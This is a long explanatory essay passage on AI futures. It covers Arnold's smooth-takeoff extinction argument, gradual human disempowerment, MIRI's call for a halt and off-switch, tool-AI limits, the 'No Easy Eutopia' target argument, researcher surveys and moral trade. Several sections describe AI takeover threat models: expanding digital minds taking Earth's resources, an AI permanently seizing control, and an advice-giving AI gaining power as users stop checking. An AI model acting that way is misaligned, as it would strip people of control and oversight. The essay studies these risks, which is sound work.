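Raymond Arnold, who writes on LessWrong, expects disaster even if most of what optimists hope for comes true. In *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, he supposes that superintelligence is fairly nice, that experiments on weaker systems give useful lessons, and that good defences stop any AI from suddenly seizing power. He even supposes that the Earth is set aside as a protected zone within the new machine economy. But in this scenario nobody fully solves alignment, and no global authority controls AI development. Arnold guesses that most biological humans would die, or die out, within 10 to 80 years, and he considers 80 very unrealistic. Some might survive as digital copies, perhaps not entirely by choice.

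His reason is natural selection. Digital minds are easy to copy and modify, and at least one line of them will probably try to expand as fast as it can. Its descendants will then have more resources than those of lines that limit their growth. This does little harm while the solar system has spare resources, but once they run short, the expanding lines have reason to take what others hold, including the Earth.

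How soon an expanding line catches up with everyone else combined depends on how much faster it grows. If it starts with a millionth of their holdings and doubles its holdings relative to theirs every year, it catches up in twenty years. If each relative doubling takes a decade, it needs two centuries. Arnold expects it to take decades because digital minds could go through hundreds or thousands of years of change in a single calendar year.

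He also doubts that niceness would survive temptation. In the video game Factorio, a player stranded on a planet builds mines and factories while the native creatures attack them. Arnold tried not to harm the creatures, but the only oil he could find lay under one of their colonies. He eventually found oil elsewhere, though this took much longer, and he felt some sympathy for people who build empires. Real empires repeatedly took land from weaker peoples, although the people running them had human values. That history is good evidence that such values don't reliably protect the weak, but weaker evidence for extinction, since many conquered peoples survived.

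The obvious objection is that superintelligent minds would foresee this and agree to prevent it. Arnold accepts that such an agreement would solve the problem, but they would have to reach it while the minds that care about people are still stronger. The economist Robin Hanson, whose ideas Arnold builds on, objects that holding back every expanding line forever would take an absurd amount of power and might stifle much that is valuable. This is Bostrom's difficulty on a far larger scale, and Arnold agrees that it makes the problem hard. A commenter on the post prefers to muddle through, because nobody who saw the first industrial steam engines in 1712 could have planned for their consequences. Arnold says he is not very confident, but that nobody has yet given him a convincing counterargument.

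### Whether competition makes states treat their citizens badly

States compete as well. At a July 2025 workshop on the world after human-level AI, Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, presented work with Allan Dafoe arguing that technological competition can sometimes push states to reduce protections for their own citizens. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* summarizes the talks.

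*Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*, a set of notes by an attendee (Schaeffer, 2025), lays out the steps of the argument. A society's institutions affect both how well its people live and how well it competes with other societies, so competition selects among institutions over time. If a new technology gives an advantage to institutions that limit welfare, those institutions will spread, even if the technology looks harmless. Kulveit and colleagues quote an earlier paper by MacInnes and colleagues on this point: "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

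Schaeffer couldn't tell whether the talk was full of platitudes or clearly wrong. Its premises are hard to deny, so the argument depends on which institutions a technology favours. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, states that share power with a strong society end up more capable than despotic ones, so competition between states should help citizens. An army of machines could reverse this, because a government that no longer needs healthy, educated and loyal soldiers can spend money on weapons that would otherwise have gone to its people's health and education.

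Liam Patell of GovAI, an AI governance research organization, spoke next and disagreed. He used evolutionary game theory, which studies how more successful strategies displace others, to argue that citizens can keep their welfare in some equilibria under certain conditions, such as when only two states compete.

A simple repeated game, which is not Patell's model, shows one reason why the number of states might matter. Suppose that two states each gain 3 units a decade if both treat their citizens well and 1 if both exploit them. If only one state exploits its citizens, it gains 4 that decade, but the other state does the same from the next decade on. The first state gains one extra unit now and loses two in every later decade, so exploiting its citizens is worthwhile only if its government values each decade at less than a third of the one before.

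Restraint of this kind is fragile when many states have to keep it up. If each state has a 95% chance of sticking to it for a decade, the chance that all of them do is about 90% with two states and 36% with twenty.

An equilibrium between two states also requires both to survive. In *Conflict, Evolution, Hegemony, and the Power of the State*, Levine and Modica model conflict between societies, where the more powerful society has the advantage. When outsiders have little influence, the model tends towards a single dominant state, or hegemon. In their simple example, the hegemon has inefficiently high taxes, highly paid officials and low welfare. Patell's result therefore counts against the claim that competition must hurt citizens, but it gives little reassurance if AI lets one state defeat the other.

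### Whether people would notice, and what they would still own

Obedient and honest AI systems could warn users who are giving away too much control, which is a good answer to the worry that people would lose control without noticing. Millions of people might hear the same warning at once, which would help them organize. But a warning doesn't remove the incentive to delegate. A manager who learns that delegating to AI weakens human control in the long run still loses business next month if her competitors delegate and she doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues stress that society can drift away from what people want even while every AI does exactly what its user asked.

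Advice alone can also shift power. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) examines an AI that can only talk. The AI gains power as fast as its user stops second-guessing it, and its answers affect how fast that happens. Testing before release that no single answer can do much harm therefore misses the danger, because the user's trust keeps changing afterwards. An honest AI could tell users to check its work, but people with good reason to trust an adviser tend to stop checking.

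Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but to become a weaker check on the companies and governments that profit from replacing people. Politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law means. Officials could no longer explain decisions that only other AI systems could review. A government that needs neither its citizens' work nor their taxes would also have less to lose by ignoring them or taking away their rights. But while governments still depend on people, voters could use elections to set limits that would be hard to win later.

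Property raises a similar problem. Millidge (2025), whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, points out that England's landed aristocrats lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting from a strong position. Suppose a family's savings grow 5% a year while an AI-driven economy grows 30%. After twenty years the family is more than two and a half times richer, but its share of the economy has shrunk to about a seventieth of what it was. Families who owned a broad slice of the AI economy would keep pace, so spreading ownership widely would help a great deal. But most people own little of it, and ownership protects people only as long as someone enforces their property rights.

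Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and show society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People respond to what they believe is coming, and their protests and political movements could redirect AI long before it replaced them. If people in the toy calculation respond to each point of lost influence by winning back r points, the loss becomes d/(1 − 2k + r). When k is 0.5, an r of 0.5 turns a total loss into a loss of 20 points.

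The criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss attempts to resist and argue that these often shift the problem elsewhere. They also give a reason to expect r to fall. People resist with the money, votes and public voice they are losing, and a state with advanced AI might stop protests before they start. So early resistance should achieve much more than late resistance. Jedlička doesn't promise that resistance would end well either, and warns that fear of advanced AI might itself cause major social conflict.

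### The case for not building it yet

MIRI concludes that the world should halt progress towards superintelligence until someone knows how to align it, which could take several generations of researchers. Rules in the United States and a few allied countries would not be enough, because MIRI expects a superintelligence to kill everyone no matter who builds it. As a first step, it asks governments to build an "off switch". Governments would track specialized AI hardware, confine advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites, and agree in advance on who can order a shutdown and how. This system could also stop a smaller accident, so governments that reject a halt might still want it.

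A halt needs some of the global governance that Bostrom described, but much less surveillance, because inspectors would watch large computing sites rather than every citizen's private life. Inspection becomes harder if a dangerous system needs less hardware each year, and a long halt gives researchers time to find ways to reduce the hardware needed.

Meeting MIRI's condition for ending the halt would not solve the gradual problem. A superintelligence that did what its owners asked could still leave everyone else without work or bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues, who do not call for a halt, suggest limits on what AI systems may own or decide, taxes on AI revenue that would help pay for human participation, and AI delegates that represent people's interests. They describe the limits as mostly stopgaps, because a country that adopts them on its own may fall behind countries that don't.

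In his essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre would allow all AI systems except one kind. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), he sees the danger in systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A program that predicts protein shapes better than any scientist does not belong to this group, because it does one job and does not act on its own. At the July 2025 workshop, Beatrice Erkers of the organization Existential Hope described a similar "tool-AI" future, in which countries or companies coordinate to limit AI systems that act by themselves.

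This proposal addresses both routes to losing control, because an AI that can replace people in most jobs needs roughly the same three properties as one that could seize power. The proposal is weakest on autonomy, which is the easiest of the three to add. A company can let a capable, general AI adviser carry out its own recommendations, and a user who approves every recommendation without reading it gives the AI much the same autonomy.

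## The view that a very good future is a small target

People could survive the transition to advanced AI and keep control of it, but still get a future far worse than it could have been. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue that this outcome is likely unless people deliberately aim for something better.

They measure futures against the best feasible future, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A mostly-great future has at least half the value of the best feasible one, and a eutopia, or near-best future, has at least 90%. Extinction scores zero if nothing of moral value replaces humanity.

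These percentages are claims about gambles. A future is worth less than half as much as eutopia if a coin toss between eutopia and early extinction would be better than having that future for certain. So anyone who thinks that most happy, prosperous futures fall below the halfway mark must also prefer a 60% chance of eutopia and a 40% chance of early extinction to most of them. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this isn't intuitive.

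"No Easy Eutopia" is about what fraction of the futures in which humanity survives would be mostly great, weighted by how likely each future is, if nobody makes a serious, coordinated effort to bring about the best one. It compares the problem to sailing to an island, with the fraction as the island's size. A small island may still be easy to reach for a crew that navigates well or can send out many boats.

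### What a comfortable society could get wrong

Since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies with some mixture of slavery, the subjugation of women and brutal punishment. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that these practices rested on moral beliefs and weren't forced by a lack of resources. Even the victims often didn't see that the practices were wrong.

The present may be no better. Farming keeps tens of billions of animals in misery every year, and this suffering may cancel most or all of the gains in human welfare over the past few centuries. People who care less about animals often see some other disaster. Opponents of abortion point to more than 70 million abortions a year, and people who care equally about everyone in the world point to the millions of children who die of easily preventable diseases. Many religious people think most of the world follows the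 wrong faith or none.

These views can't all be right, because some of them contradict others. But if any of them is right, the world is failing badly in a way that many people don't recognize. This is weaker evidence about the future, because societies eventually abolished slavery, and greater wealth would prevent many of the child deaths. So the argument works only if there are mistakes that wealth and freedom would not correct.

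Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live at any one time, all very happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature is thriving, and animals suffer very little.

Suppose this society also runs vast numbers of conscious computer programs. No policy towards them is safe on every reasonable moral view. If people can own them and treat them like other software, most of the minds in existence may have much worse lives than they could have had. Owning them might also be wrong even if they are happy. But if the programs get full voting rights, they could soon outnumber human voters and control almost everything, which would be a disaster if human values matter in some special way.

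The society could also be wrong about what makes a life go well. Some philosophers think only pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter, others think getting what you want matters, and others include things like knowledge and friendship. The disagreement makes little difference today, because money, health and education usually make a life better according to all of these theories. A society that can design new kinds of minds would have to choose between them. It could fill the galaxy with machines that feel constant bliss and understand nothing, or with people who lead full and difficult lives, and each choice would waste nearly all of the future's potential value according to some theories.

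A civilization could also make the mistake of staying too small. If more happy lives make the world better, one that stays in a single solar system gives up almost all the value it could have created, though nobody living there would miss the people who were never born.

This last point suggests an objection. If the members of a society would approve of it even after long and careful thought, it is hard to see what standard the society has failed to meet. People who think that only this kind of approval matters will consider the target much larger. But the approval would have to come from careful thought, since a technologically advanced society could engineer its children to be satisfied with very little.

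### When one mistake ruins everything else

One mistake can do this much damage if the value of a future is the product of several factors. With three factors at 80% of their best levels, the future has 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, of its possible value. With ten factors at that level, it has only 11%. If the value were the average of the factors, it would be 80% of the possible value in both cases.

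Moorhouse and MacAskill also draw each factor at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. When five factors are multiplied together, the average future scores about 0.03 and a future at the 99.9th percentile scores 0.48. Only about 1.5% of futures score at least half of that 0.48. If the factors were averaged instead, about 69% of futures would score at least half of the new 99.9th-percentile score.

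Multiplying is right when one thing is worth little without another. For example, the total happiness of a population is its size times its average happiness, so a galaxy full of machines that feel nothing contains no happiness. When the parts of a future don't depend on each other, it is right to add their values instead. If one planet is a paradise and another is a prison, the prison doesn't make the people in the paradise worse off.

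Many cases fall between the two. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention someone whose life is going very well except for severe depression. Depression takes away much of the pleasure of work and friendship, but it rarely makes them worthless. If a factor never falls below one half, it can't reduce the total value by more than half.

The small fraction also depends on treating the factors as independent, but a society that thinks carefully about digital minds probably thinks carefully about other questions too. In the extreme case where all five factors always take the same value, about 13% of futures are mostly great instead of 1.5%, which is still a minority but one that few people would call a tiny target.

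### Which moral views make the target small

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view "fussy" if it implies that a mostly-great future would be very unlikely (for example, less than 1% likely) without a serious effort to reach one. They call a view "easygoing" if it implies that a wide range of futures would be mostly great.

The clearest fussy views are linear, which means that twice the resources can produce twice the value, without limit. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so on a linear view, an ideal civilization that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one twenty-billionth of the possible value.

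Even a civilization that used every galaxy would need to use them well for the future to be very good. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that the best uses of resources probably produce far more value than almost all others. Bertrand Russell wrote that the ecstasy of love was so great that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of it. He was probably exaggerating, but in one survey more than half of respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Minds very different from human ones might be capable of much better experiences.

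*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), another Forethought paper, treats this as less certain. It notes that perceived brightness and loudness grow roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and that pleasure may do the same. It also offers a choice between ten years as good as the best moments of your life, and three days of the best possible experience followed by almost ten years of nothing good or bad. Ten years is about 1,200 times as long as three days, so preferring the first option implies that the best possible experience is less than about 1,200 times as good as the best moments of your life. The paper leaves open whether the best uses of resources are a thousand times better than almost all other likely uses.

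A linear view can be fussy even without such a large gap. If most resources go to uses less than half as good as the best, and few go to the very best, the future will usually not be mostly great. But the rarity of the best uses among all possible ones does little to show that few resources will go to them. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that almost no arrangement of matter is a working car, yet General Motors reliably produces working cars.

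Someone who holds a linear view must also prefer a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, to a guaranteed common-sense utopia in one solar system. Many people find this consequence absurd, and it is a good reason to think that value has an upper limit. If a common-sense utopia already comes close to that limit, the target is large.

Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that most views with a limit are fussy too. Suppose that x good worlds have a total value of x/(1 + x), which never reaches 1. In an otherwise empty universe, two good worlds are worth only a third more than one. But if a thousand good worlds already exist elsewhere, adding two is worth 1.998 times as much as adding one. The universe is probably so large, with so many other civilizations in it, that humanity's contribution would hardly bring total value closer to the limit, so such a view is linear in practice.

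The limit could instead apply only to the difference that humanity makes. It then matters how the view combines good and bad. Let one unit of good be a common-sense utopia in one solar system, and let one unit of bad be enough misery to cancel it. One method applies the formula to the good and the bad separately, then subtracts. The other subtracts first and applies the formula to what is left. About 10²² star systems are within reach, which gives these values:

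| Future | Formula first, then subtract | Subtract first, then formula |
|---|---|---|
| One common-sense utopia | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10²² good star systems, none bad | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The same, but one is bad | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| The same, but ten are bad | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| A million good galaxies, a million bad ones, and one common-sense utopia | 0.00 | 0.50 |

With the first method, one bad star system out of 10²² is enough to halve the value of the future. Many people also think that the worst lives are much worse than the best lives are good. If they are right, even less misery would have the same effect. Unlike on linear views, a civilization can waste most of its resources and still reach the target, but the target is tiny because the civilization must produce almost nothing bad.

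The second method sets a low bar, because a civilization can contain a lot of misery and still come close to the limit. But in the last row, a single small utopia moves a future with a million galaxies of misery from worthless to mostly great. The method also has a problem if there is no limit to how bad things can get. According to *Beyond Existential Risk*, even a one in 10²² chance that someone turns all reachable resources to producing misery would then outweigh every good future, and human extinction would look desirable.

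Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude by elimination that easygoing views are unlikely to be correct, but the linear view also has a serious defect. Someone who finds its gamble harder to accept than the last row of the table can reasonably still believe that the target is large. The argument also assumes that any two futures can be compared and their values put on a numerical scale. Some people think that certain futures are too different to compare, and for them "half as good as the best" may have no clear meaning.

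Dividing one's confidence between several views also doesn't settle whether the target is small. Suppose that common-sense utopia scores 0.0001 on a linear view and 0.8 on each of two views with limits, and that someone finds all three equally plausible. The average is 0.53, just over the threshold. But this average assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future is the same on all three views. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that the more plausible ways of comparing the views give the linear one more weight, which makes the target small again.

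### Whether futures fall into two groups

A future that misses a small target can be nearly as good as one that hits it, or it can be worthless. A future worth 45% of the best feasible one is not mostly great, but it still has considerable value. Bostrom has argued that anyone who cares impartially about the whole future should concentrate on avoiding existential catastrophe, which covers extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of potential. He thinks this advice is most useful if likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones.

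*Beyond Existential Risk* calls this claim Dichotomy, and makes it stricter. Almost all likely futures are either close to worthless or close to some very high value, and nothing people do can produce anything in between. To show what depends on the claim, the paper splits the effect of an action into two parts. Let P be the chance of avoiding catastrophe and K the average value of the future if people avoid it. An action that changes P₀ to P₁ and K₀ to K₁ changes expected value by

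(P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀)

If Dichotomy is true, the second part is always close to zero. In one of the paper's examples, a strong world government reduces the risk of extinction from engineered diseases from 1% to zero, but its authoritarian rule makes the future 5% worse for as long as civilization lasts. With K₀ set at 1, the first part is +0.01 and the second is −0.05, so the world government does more harm than good, even though someone who only tried to avoid catastrophe would support it.

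Bostrom expects two groups because he thinks many reasonably good civilizations would approach the best one over time. In landscape terms, the best future would have a wide basin of attraction. *Beyond Existential Risk* offers the counterexample of an immortal dictator, who might never learn what is good, or might learn it and not care. If he suspected that moral arguments would change his mind, he could make sure he never heard them.

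A more interesting defence of the wide basin starts from how very rich people might spend. Suppose that the satisfaction someone gets from spending on himself grows with the logarithm of the amount, while each unit he spends on a moral cause adds a millionth of a point. He then spends his first million units on himself and the rest on the cause, so if he has a billion, the cause gets 99.9% even though he cares about it very little. But the cause may be a bad one, such as building endless temples to his favourite god. Some selfish desires, such as wanting to live as long as possible, may also have no limit.

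Dichotomy could also be true because the best uses of resources are vastly better than the rest. A civilization that devoted itself to those uses would then have an enormously good future, and any other would have almost nothing by comparison. But futures would still not fall into two groups if different people controlled different parts of space. If people who pursue the best uses held 30% of the resources, the future would have about 30% of its possible value, so even a small change in their share would make some difference.

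The paper's last argument is that nobody should be confident about any of this. Someone who thinks Dichotomy is as likely as not should expect some futures in the middle, and should value efforts to improve futures that avoid catastrophe roughly half as much as if Dichotomy were certainly false. This holds only if the stakes are similar either way. Dichotomy would deserve more weight if its best futures were far better than the best futures without it. But by the same reasoning, theories with even higher stakes would deserve still more weight, without limit, which is a good reason to distrust that reasoning.

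### The two-group picture in the debate about AI

The two-group picture on LessWrong is usually that everyone dies if people build a powerful AI without solving alignment, and that the result is close to utopia if they solve it. Lovre Pesut describes this story in *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction of the distribution of future value*, and adds that it reduces a view of the future to two numbers, the probability of doom and the time until the AI arrives.

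In 2022, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of MIRI sorted futures into seven grades, from "strong utopia", with at least 95% of the future's potential value, down to "strong dystopia". Soares estimated how likely each grade was in different circumstances, including one in which people never build superintelligence. He gave people in that case about an 82% chance of filling their part of the universe with glorious but merely human civilizations, or doing better. He thinks a truly amazing future would require superintelligence. On his estimates, then, a middling future is likely, but only if people never build superintelligence.

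When people do build it, the grades depend heavily on definitions. In the good case, people have solved every problem in aiming the AI at what they would ideally want, so a nearly ideal result is unsurprising. In the bad case, as Bensinger understood it, an AI permanently takes control and does something other than exactly what people wanted. This includes both an AI that destroys everything of value and one whose goals are fairly close to human ones. The probability of a middling outcome therefore depends on whether partial success at alignment is possible. MIRI's leaders doubt that it is, for the same reasons they expect extinction.

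Pesut expects a future more like the present, in which many people and groups have to compromise. He thinks that by the time any AI could permanently disempower humanity, weaker AI systems will have changed the world and, on balance, made it more resilient. He also expects AI's abilities to stay uneven, so an AI that is brilliant at mathematics might be ordinary at everything else. He thinks that alignment is more likely to be easy than the LessWrong story implies, and that people could trade with AI systems.

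Pesut also doubts that people would use aligned AI for anything as ambitious as working out what humanity would want if it knew more and thought longer, and then doing it. This moves his estimate away from both ends of the scale.

He calls his reasons a quick list and attaches no numbers to them. They are also better reasons to expect a messy few decades than a mixed final outcome. A slow transition makes it less likely that one AI decides everything in a day, but over a century people could still lose all their influence.

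Futures in the bad group may also vary in value. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that on total utilitarianism, which ranks futures by their total welfare, a future run by unaligned AI is not clearly worse than the alternatives. The theory gives no special weight to human preferences, so the value of such a future depends largely on whether the AI systems are conscious or create conscious beings. Total utilitarianism is also one of the linear views on which futures run by people are likely to waste most of their potential. In Forethought's *Better Futures*, MacAskill roughly estimates that humanity has a better than 80% chance of surviving this century, but he expects a future in which it survives to be less than 10% as good as the best feasible one. If so, the average future under human control is much closer in value to extinction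 than to eutopia, and an AI-run future with many happy minds might be better than that average.

### Why attractors don't imply two outcomes

Attractors are the states a civilization tends towards, and Dichotomy is about how much those states are worth. There can be any number of attractors, and their values can lie anywhere between worthless and ideal. In the second toy equation, the attractors at −1, 0 and 1 might be worth 2%, 60% and 35% as much as the best feasible future. Changing these values would not change the pull towards each attractor.

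Even if every valley is either worthless or ideal, the value of the whole future can lie in between. Suppose a thousand separate settlements each follow the first toy equation, with a worthless attractor at −1 and an ideal one at 1, and each has an even chance of starting on either side of the ridge. Each settlement ends up either worthless or ideal, but in 95% of cases, between 47% and 53% of them are ideal, so the future as a whole is worth about half of what it could have been. If a single world government followed the same equation, the whole future would be either worthless or ideal.

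Futures could also fall into two groups without any attractors. For example, everything might depend on whether one particular kind of mind was conscious, with nothing pulling civilizations towards the right or wrong choice about such minds.

### What AI researchers expect

Several thousand AI researchers have estimated the odds of a good or bad future in surveys by AI Impacts, a research group. It ran the surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ* on their methods by Katja Grace, who led all four. One question asks respondents to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of AI that outperforms people: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad. Its example of an extremely good effect is rapid growth in human flourishing, and its example of an extremely bad one is human extinction.

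Of the 2,778 respondents to the 2023 survey, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. But 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. Many researchers therefore take both extremes seriously. That alone doesn't support Dichotomy, which also requires them to give almost no probability to the three middle answers.

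AI Impacts ran the newest survey in December 2024 but only published the results in September 2026. Respondents gave an average chance of 18%, and a median of 10%, for extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, according to *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that a quarter of respondents gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more. He takes this to mean that the field can't agree on anything.

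These figures are even weaker evidence about Dichotomy, because they cover only the worst outcomes. The remaining 90% of the median researcher's probability could include anything from eutopia to a world that AI barely changes. Low estimates also don't show that AI is safe if left alone, because some optimists probably expect governments to ban or severely restrict it, as one reader of Hanania's article points out.

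According to SMARTmania, 1,489 people answered, and only about a tenth of those AI Impacts contacted took part. If those who didn't reply would have averaged 5%, the average for everyone contacted would be about 6%. Critics also object that skill in building AI doesn't make someone good at predicting its effects on civilization. AI Impacts maintains that people underestimate how robust the survey is because they misunderstand its methods.

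The answers are also nearly two years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since then. In a newer survey, more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced AI (Sandle 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). That question was about policy, so the responses don't show how researchers' estimates of the odds have changed.

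The five-way question also uses a different scale from Moorhouse and MacAskill's. A researcher would probably call a world without poverty or disease extremely good. On a linear view, if that world never spread beyond the solar system, it would be worth less than a billionth of the best feasible future.

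## The view that agreement and trade can reach a good future

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the sequel to "No Easy Eutopia", MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a good future to a small target that people can hit if they aim at it, as engineers did when they learned to build aircraft. They describe two ways this might happen. Most people might come to agree on what is good and pursue it, or a minority might do so and trade with everyone else.

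MacAskill once thought that if humanity survives, the future would be worth, on average, less than 1% as much as the best feasible one. These arguments raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and he lowered it to between 5% and 10% after closer analysis.

### Whether most people would come to agree

The hope for agreement is that most people with power will form an accurate moral view and act on it. To do so, they must want to do whatever is best, which philosophers call wanting the good "de dicto". Someone with this motive would stop helping the poor if she learned that something else would do more good, while someone who helps because she cares about the poor may carry on. If only a few possible futures are good, reaching one requires this motive because nobody yet knows which futures those are.

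If people reliably converged in this way, even a world dictator would have a good chance of producing a mostly-great future, because he would work out what was best and come to want it. A surprising number of readers of the essay's drafts believed this.

Past moral progress seems to support this view. Over the last few centuries, much of the world has turned against slavery, accepted democracy and improved its treatment of women. Even most dictatorships now pretend to be democratic. If education and wisdom caused these changes, more of both should bring further progress.

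MacAskill and Moorhouse find this evidence weak. People judge the past by values they inherited from it, so history would look like progress whichever way it had gone. Liberal values may also have spread because they suited industrial economies, an advantage that could disappear once human work has no economic value. Pressure can also produce agreement. In 1890, after long pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church reported a divine revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. *Convergence and Compromise* also cites a study that found that values in Western countries and the rest of the world have diverged over the past 40 years, though MacAskill and Moorhouse haven't vetted it.

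*Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* similarly concludes that a historical trend towards agreement is not enough to defend moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. The defence also needs a real history of how the agreement came about.

Much past progress also came from victims who protested, went on strike and persuaded others. People slaughter about 200 million chickens a day, and chickens can't organize. Designers could make digital minds that never complain, however badly people treat them.

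A reader, OscarD, gives a more hopeful account in the comments on *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary of the essay. He suggests that most people follow the morals of those around them, but a few look for moral truth, and over many generations their steady influence might move everyone else towards it. Moorhouse replied that false ideas may spread more easily than true ones. OscarD answered that true ideas could still become more widely accepted unless being true made them less catchy, which he thinks unlikely.

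### What people might conclude with help from AI

AI could make people much better at reflecting. Bostrom has compared the best human philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, barely able to do philosophy. Many moral disputes are also partly about facts. Two people may disagree about legalizing euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, and a good AI adviser could help them find out who is right.

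More reflection could drive people's views apart. Two people who start from the same place will still be close together after walking ten metres, but may be far apart after a hundred miles. MacAskill and Moorhouse model reflection as a random walk, in which the expected distance between two views grows with the square root of time. In this model, reflecting 10,000 times as long would leave the views 100 times as far apart.

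This model assumes that nothing pulls people towards the truth, and even a weak pull would change the result. After 10,000 random steps, a walker is typically about 100 step lengths from the start. If each step also closes 1% of the remaining distance to the truth, the walker ends up about seven step lengths from the truth and stays roughly that close however long the walk lasts. The result therefore depends on whether good arguments exert such a pull.

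People must also want to act on the conclusions they would reach through reflection, and they may not. Politicians, for example, usually choose advisers who share their worldview and ask them how to carry it out. Similarly, someone who suspects that he would give his money to strangers after ages of reflection might still buy his partner a birthday present now.

If people become more generous once they have met their own wants, billionaires should already show it. They give away about $50 billion a year, which is only 6% of what their fortunes would earn at a 5% return. But they reinvest most of that income, and Forethought estimates that giving makes up perhaps 20% to 50% of what they spend.

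Altruists might also come to own more of the world because they are more willing to save for the distant future. If they started with 1% of all wealth, and theirs grew 5% a year while everyone else's grew 3%, they would own half after about 240 years. But the most important decisions may come much sooner, and selfish or misguided people can be patient too.

### The argument from metaethics

MacAskill and Moorhouse's main argument against expecting most people to agree draws on metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether anything makes them true.

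If moral realism is true, there is a correct moral view for people to agree on. But that view may seem alien to them, and following it may mean giving up much of what they want. If believing a moral claim is enough to motivate someone, people may avoid learning the truth, as some avoid lectures about giving to charity. If it isn't enough, they may accept the truth without acting on it.

If moral realism is false, the correct view for each person might be whatever that person would want after ideal reflection. It would then be easier for people to want what is right but harder for them to agree on it. Two people might both decide to maximize pleasure and still disagree about which experiences are best and which physical systems can have them. They might also reflect differently, for example by giving different weight to their first intuitions. If they had a 90% chance of agreeing on each of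 twenty independent questions, they would have only about a 12% chance of agreeing on all twenty.

This argument relies heavily on the target being small. If a future that gets eighteen of the twenty questions right is nearly as good as the best, people don't need to agree on all of them. Some commenters also expected that, after reflection, they would want other people to get what those people want. If most people came to feel this way, they could support each other's plans despite disagreeing about a great deal. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that such sympathy would last, and compare the commenters' expectation to a six-year-old's certainty that a classmate will be her best friend for ever.

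*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that the essay assumes without argument that people would find moral truth through reflection. Some philosophers think people instead perceive right and wrong through a moral sense. If AI lacks that sense, relying on its advice could be a grave mistake. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse sees no strong reason why AI couldn't reason about morality as people do. He worries more that AI would learn to tell people what they want to hear, because developers have few agreed answers to train it on.

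MacAskill says in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival* that readers who reject moral realism can replace "correct" with something like "what I would think about ethics given ideal reflection". This substitution works for much of the argument, but it changes the odds of agreement. Each person then has their own standard of correctness, and something other than a shared moral truth would have to lead everyone else to converge on it. An estimate of the chance of agreement therefore depends heavily on whether moral realism is true, which philosophers have not settled.

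### How trade could work without agreement

In *Moral Trade*, Ord defines moral trade as an exchange after which both sides feel that the world is better or that they have better met their moral obligations. For example, Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, so Bob starts recycling and Annie stops littering. MacAskill and Moorhouse think such trade is the most likely way to reach a mostly-great future. In their view, only a minority, perhaps as small as one person in a million, needs to hold the correct view and want to act on it.

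The gains from trade can be large when people care about different things. Suppose there are 10 units of resources nearby and 90 far away. Person A wants a beautiful home region, so values each nearby unit at 10 and each distant one at 0.1. Person B wants as many happy lives as possible anywhere, so values every unit at 1.

| Division | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| Each takes half of everything | 54.5 | 50 |
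| A takes everything nearby, B everything distant | 100 | 90 |
| One side takes everything | 109 for A | 100 for B |

Trade gives each side at least 90% of the most it could have had, though they still disagree about what matters.

B can do well even from a weak position. Suppose B starts with only 5% of each kind of resource, which is 0.5 nearby units and 4.5 distant ones. A would give up to 100 distant units for each nearby one, so B could trade its nearby holdings for 50 distant units and end with 54.5, more than half of what it could get by owning everything. If A bargains harder and gives only 10 for each, B ends with 9.5. How well a minority does depends on its bargaining power and on how little others want what it wants.

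If A also valued every unit at 1, neither side would gain from swapping units. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this problem to grow. People with enough money for their ordinary needs may turn to desires that have no limit, such as owning more galaxies than a rival. Similar values don't guarantee good deals, because two people who both care most about worship but believe in different gods may have little to offer each other.

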